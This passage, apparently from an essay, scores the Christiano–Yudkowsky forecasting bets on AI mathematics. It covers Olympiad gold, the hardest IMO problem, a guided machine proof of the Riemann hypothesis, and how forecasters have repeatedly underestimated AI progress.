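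A commenter on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a page where people bet on the question with play money, noted that scores on the MATH benchmark had risen far faster in one year than forecasters had predicted. If Cotra's bet had used MATH, that alone wouldn't have won it for Yudkowsky, because the forecasters had predicted scores by a certain date rather than for a certain size of model.

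### Olympiad gold by 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which school students have nine hours over two days to solve six problems. A gold medal usually takes about five full solutions, though four are enough in some years. Christiano, who was at the 2008 contest, first said in November 2021 that an AI gold was significantly more than five years away. He then put the chance of one by the end of 2025 at less than 4 per cent.

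Christiano looked through ten past contests and imagined how a very good theorem-proving program would do. He thought a gold medal looked possible in two and tough but possible in four more, so he raised his probability to 8 per cent. Yudkowsky put less work into his forecast. When he heard that forecasters on Metaculus gave a similar challenge about 8 per cent, he answered that his own probability was at least 16 per cent.

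In July 2025 experimental language models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. A commenter on Christiano's post reports that the Manifold market paid out and that he confirmed the result. Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability Christiano had, which makes a likelihood ratio of 2, or one bit of evidence. Someone who had trusted the two men equally should now think Yudkowsky's view about twice as likely to be right as Christiano's. Christiano agreed that a smaller update would be reasonable, because neither of them had thought very carefully about the question.

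The models solved five of the six problems, which favours Christiano. He had said that an AI that won gold would have only about a 20 per cent chance of solving all six. He guessed that Yudkowsky would say 50 per cent or more, expecting AI to move quickly past the human level. If Yudkowsky had accepted 50 per cent, the result would have counted in Christiano's favour by a factor of 1.6 (0.8/0.5) and cancelled most of his loss, but Yudkowsky never gave a figure.

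### The hardest problem

Christiano also gave a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025. According to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, the hardest problems require abstraction, creativity and many steps, while the easier ones mostly require care and background knowledge. Christiano thought the hardest problems would be a clearer test than a medal, which an AI might win if the questions happened to suit it.

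The closest result came in 2024, when Google DeepMind's specialised systems solved four problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold. They solved problem 6, which only five students had solved, but it didn't count as the hardest problem under a rule Christiano had written in advance. The rule picks problem 6 unless that problem is algebra and problem 3 is combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things), in which case it picks problem 3. That was the case in 2024, and the systems failed to solve problem 3. They also took too long to qualify. *AI achieves silver medal standard*, a discussion of the result, quotes DeepMind's statement that some solutions took up to three days.

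No AI solved the hardest problem in 2022 or 2023, and neither company's model solved problem 6 in 2025, so the event Christiano thought unlikely didn't happen. Yudkowsky gave no odds on it, so their forecasts can't be compared. The event also came close to happening. In July 2026, two Chinese companies announced full marks on that year's problems, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.

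### What Christiano had promised to conclude

Christiano also wrote in his post that if he lost, he would raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30 to perhaps 50 per cent, and his probability that AI would transform the world by 2040 from 25 to about 40 per cent. He said he would raise them less if AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems. That is what happened, so by his own rule his probability of a sudden takeoff should be between 30 and 50 per cent.

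Christiano thought the result would be poor evidence on other parts of the dispute. Theorem-proving had almost no trend to extrapolate and few people were investing in it, so a surprise there would be weak evidence about crowded fields. This argument was weaker by 2025, when the winning systems came from two of the best-funded AI laboratories and OpenAI said that it had used general-purpose methods. Still, the outcome looked like that of a crowded field, since systems from Google, OpenAI and a smaller company, Harmonic, all solved the same five problems.

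Shortly before the 2025 contest, Christiano wrote on Manifold that his odds had been so low partly because people tend to overestimate how hard the tasks in their own field are, and partly because Yudkowsky had naturally picked the question on which they disagreed most. But he had been surprised mainly by the speed of public progress in mathematics, which he said had "genuinely been near the 90th percentile" of what he expected.

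Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medal itself was not very informative. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rates the difficulty of Olympiad problems on a scale where 5 is easy and 50 is brutal. The five problems the models solved were rated 25 or below, and the sixth was rated 50. Google had already announced in May that one of its models had solved an American olympiad problem rated 30. The contest therefore had no problems between those AI could already solve and one that was far beyond it. Epoch AI thinks the real advance was in reliability, because the models had a single attempt at each proof and left no logical gaps in five of them.

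This is a good reason to think AI progress did not jump in July 2025. It is less relevant to the bet, which was about four years of progress. Someone who knew what AI could do in May 2025 would have learned little from the medal, but in 2021 neither man knew what AI would be able to do by then.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Yudkowsky proposed the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as a test case because a proof could come without any effect on the economy. He hoped Christiano would agree that a machine proof before a big rise in economic growth would fit Yudkowsky's view better than Christiano's. Christiano put the chance of a machine proof before world output was growing by a sustained 7 per cent a year at about one in three. He guessed that Yudkowsky would put it at over 90 per cent.

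But Yudkowsky was sure only that the growth wouldn't come first. He put the chance of a proof before the end of the world at about 65 per cent if the end was fairly far off, and 40 per cent if it was about five years away. He thought people were less likely to get around to this particular problem if they had less time.

The proof came in November 2026, a little over five years later. The IMF expects world output to grow by 3.1 per cent this year, so Christiano's condition is easily met. Dividing Yudkowsky's figures by Christiano's gives a likelihood ratio between 1.2 (0.40/0.33) and 2 (0.65/0.33). Nobody can say which of Yudkowsky's two figures applies, because that depends on when the world ends.

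Even this range probably favours Yudkowsky too much, because Christiano was forecasting a proof before 7 per cent growth and Yudkowsky a proof before the end of the world. Christiano expects 7 per cent growth well before any catastrophe, so he would have put the chance above one in three if given the later deadline. Yudkowsky would have gone slightly lower if the proof also had to come before 7 per cent growth, since he worried that growth might reach that level for reasons unrelated to AI. Comparing their forecasts for either event therefore brings their odds closer together. However, Yudkowsky wondered whether Christiano meant one in three as an upper limit, in which case the ratio could be higher.

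The proof also wasn't fully automated. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A strict judge might therefore say the event hasn't happened yet, though few people would expect a proof without guidance to take much longer.

Christiano had said on 24 September 2021 that such a proof was "not that surprising". He put formal mathematics somewhere in the middle of the useful things AI might do, and thought there would be plenty of time for it before growth reached 7 per cent. Yudkowsky had his own doubts about the test, because he suspected that existing methods might suit this kind of problem while still being far from general intelligence.

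If the two results were independent, multiplying their ratios would give between 2.4 and 4 in Yudkowsky's favour. But both happened because AI got good at mathematics unusually quickly, so the second result adds less evidence than it would on its own. Yudkowsky had also said that he might be more optimistic than Christiano about theorem-proving. His success is therefore better evidence of good judgement about mathematics than about takeoff.

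### Does AI cross the human range faster each time?

Yudkowsky did make one general prediction about the years before the end, which was that the time between AI first managing a narrow task and surpassing the best humans at it would keep getting shorter. He thought this time had already shortened between chess and Go. Christiano proposed measuring it from when AI matches a weak human to when it matches a strong one.

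The dates below are approximate. The first chess program to play in human tournaments, in 1967, was about as good as a weak club player. Another reached master level in 1983, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. Christiano's figure of one stone of improvement a year implies that Go programs were at beginner level around 1980. The mathematics entries in the table range from school competition problems to problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve.

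| Field | Beginner or ordinary student | Strong competitor | Best humans | Whole range | Upper part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1967 | 1983 | 1997 | 30 years | 14 years |
| Go | 1980 | 2012 | 2016 | 36 years | 4 years |
| Mathematics | 2021 | 2024 | 2026 | 5 years | 2 years |

The upper part of the range fits Yudkowsky's prediction well, but the whole range fits less well because Go took at least as long as chess. Mathematics was far quicker than either, but a different starting point would change that result, since computers did arithmetic better than people long before 2021 and programs were proving simple theorems in the 1950s.

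The prediction came true for mathematics, but it does little to distinguish the two men's views, because Christiano also expected future crossings to take years instead of decades. He offered to bet on how long AI would need to go from the level of a typical high-school student to that of an Olympiad medallist.

AI could also move through the range of human ability quickly without a jump. Suppose the best human would score 30 points above a weak human on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 6 points a year, the pace before reasoning models, AI would take five years to cover that range. At the more recent pace of 14 points a year, it would take just over two years, even if every step were small.

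### Surprised by speed or surprised by jumps

The same distinction applies to the bets. A forecaster who underestimates a steady rise can correct the slope after a year and make no further mistakes, but knowing the right slope in the first year doesn't prevent an error caused by a jump.

One way to tell these cases apart is to see how forecasts change as an event gets closer. After the Olympiad result, people shared the median dates public forecasters had predicted for an AI gold medal.

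| Forecast made in July | Median date for gold | Expected wait | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2043 | 22 years | 4 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 7 years | 3 years |
| 2023 | 2028 | 5 years | 2 years |
| 2024 | 2026 | 2 years | 1 year |

Most of the forecasting error had disappeared by 2022, three years before the medal. From then on, forecasters still expected the wait to be about twice as long as it was, which looks more like a steady tendency to underestimate speed than one large surprise at the end. The medal still came as some surprise. Shortly before the 2025 contest, prediction markets gave gold a low probability, and Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's model, said that the model used recently developed techniques and surprised even many of his colleagues.

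Like Christiano, forecasters in general have underestimated AI progress, often by more than he did. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. Christiano's 8 per cent was close to the specialists' figure and more than three times the superforecasters'. He had told Yudkowsky that he would happily bet against superforecasters on machine learning, and on this question he would have been right to. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's Olympiad work, had been even more pessimistic. In 2021 he predicted that AI would score 30 per cent on the MATH benchmark by July 2025, and he thought everyone else was too optimistic.

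More recent forecasts have the same bias. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Superforecasters expected the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, it had reached $100 billion by July. The error is sizeable, but the two companies were only about five months ahead of the forecast.

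Todd's own worst miss looks far less like a jump when measured in time rather than test scores. He had predicted a score of 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and models reached 94 per cent by September. Scores on a single test follow an S-shaped curve, so the same amount of progress raises them more in the middle of the range. If scores kept rising as steeply as they did between 8 and 19 per cent, going from 32 to 94 per cent would take about 11 index points, or ten months at the recent pace. Since the models also got there over three months early, Todd's forecast was a little more than a year behind. This is a rough figure because the steepness is estimated from only two models.

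Company leaders did best in Todd's comparison and were, if anything, slightly too optimistic. They know which systems are in training and how much their companies plan to spend, so their success suggests that much of the recent progress was predictable for people with the right information. This evidence is weak, because leaders with products to sell tend to be optimistic anyway, and optimists look well informed when progress is rapid.
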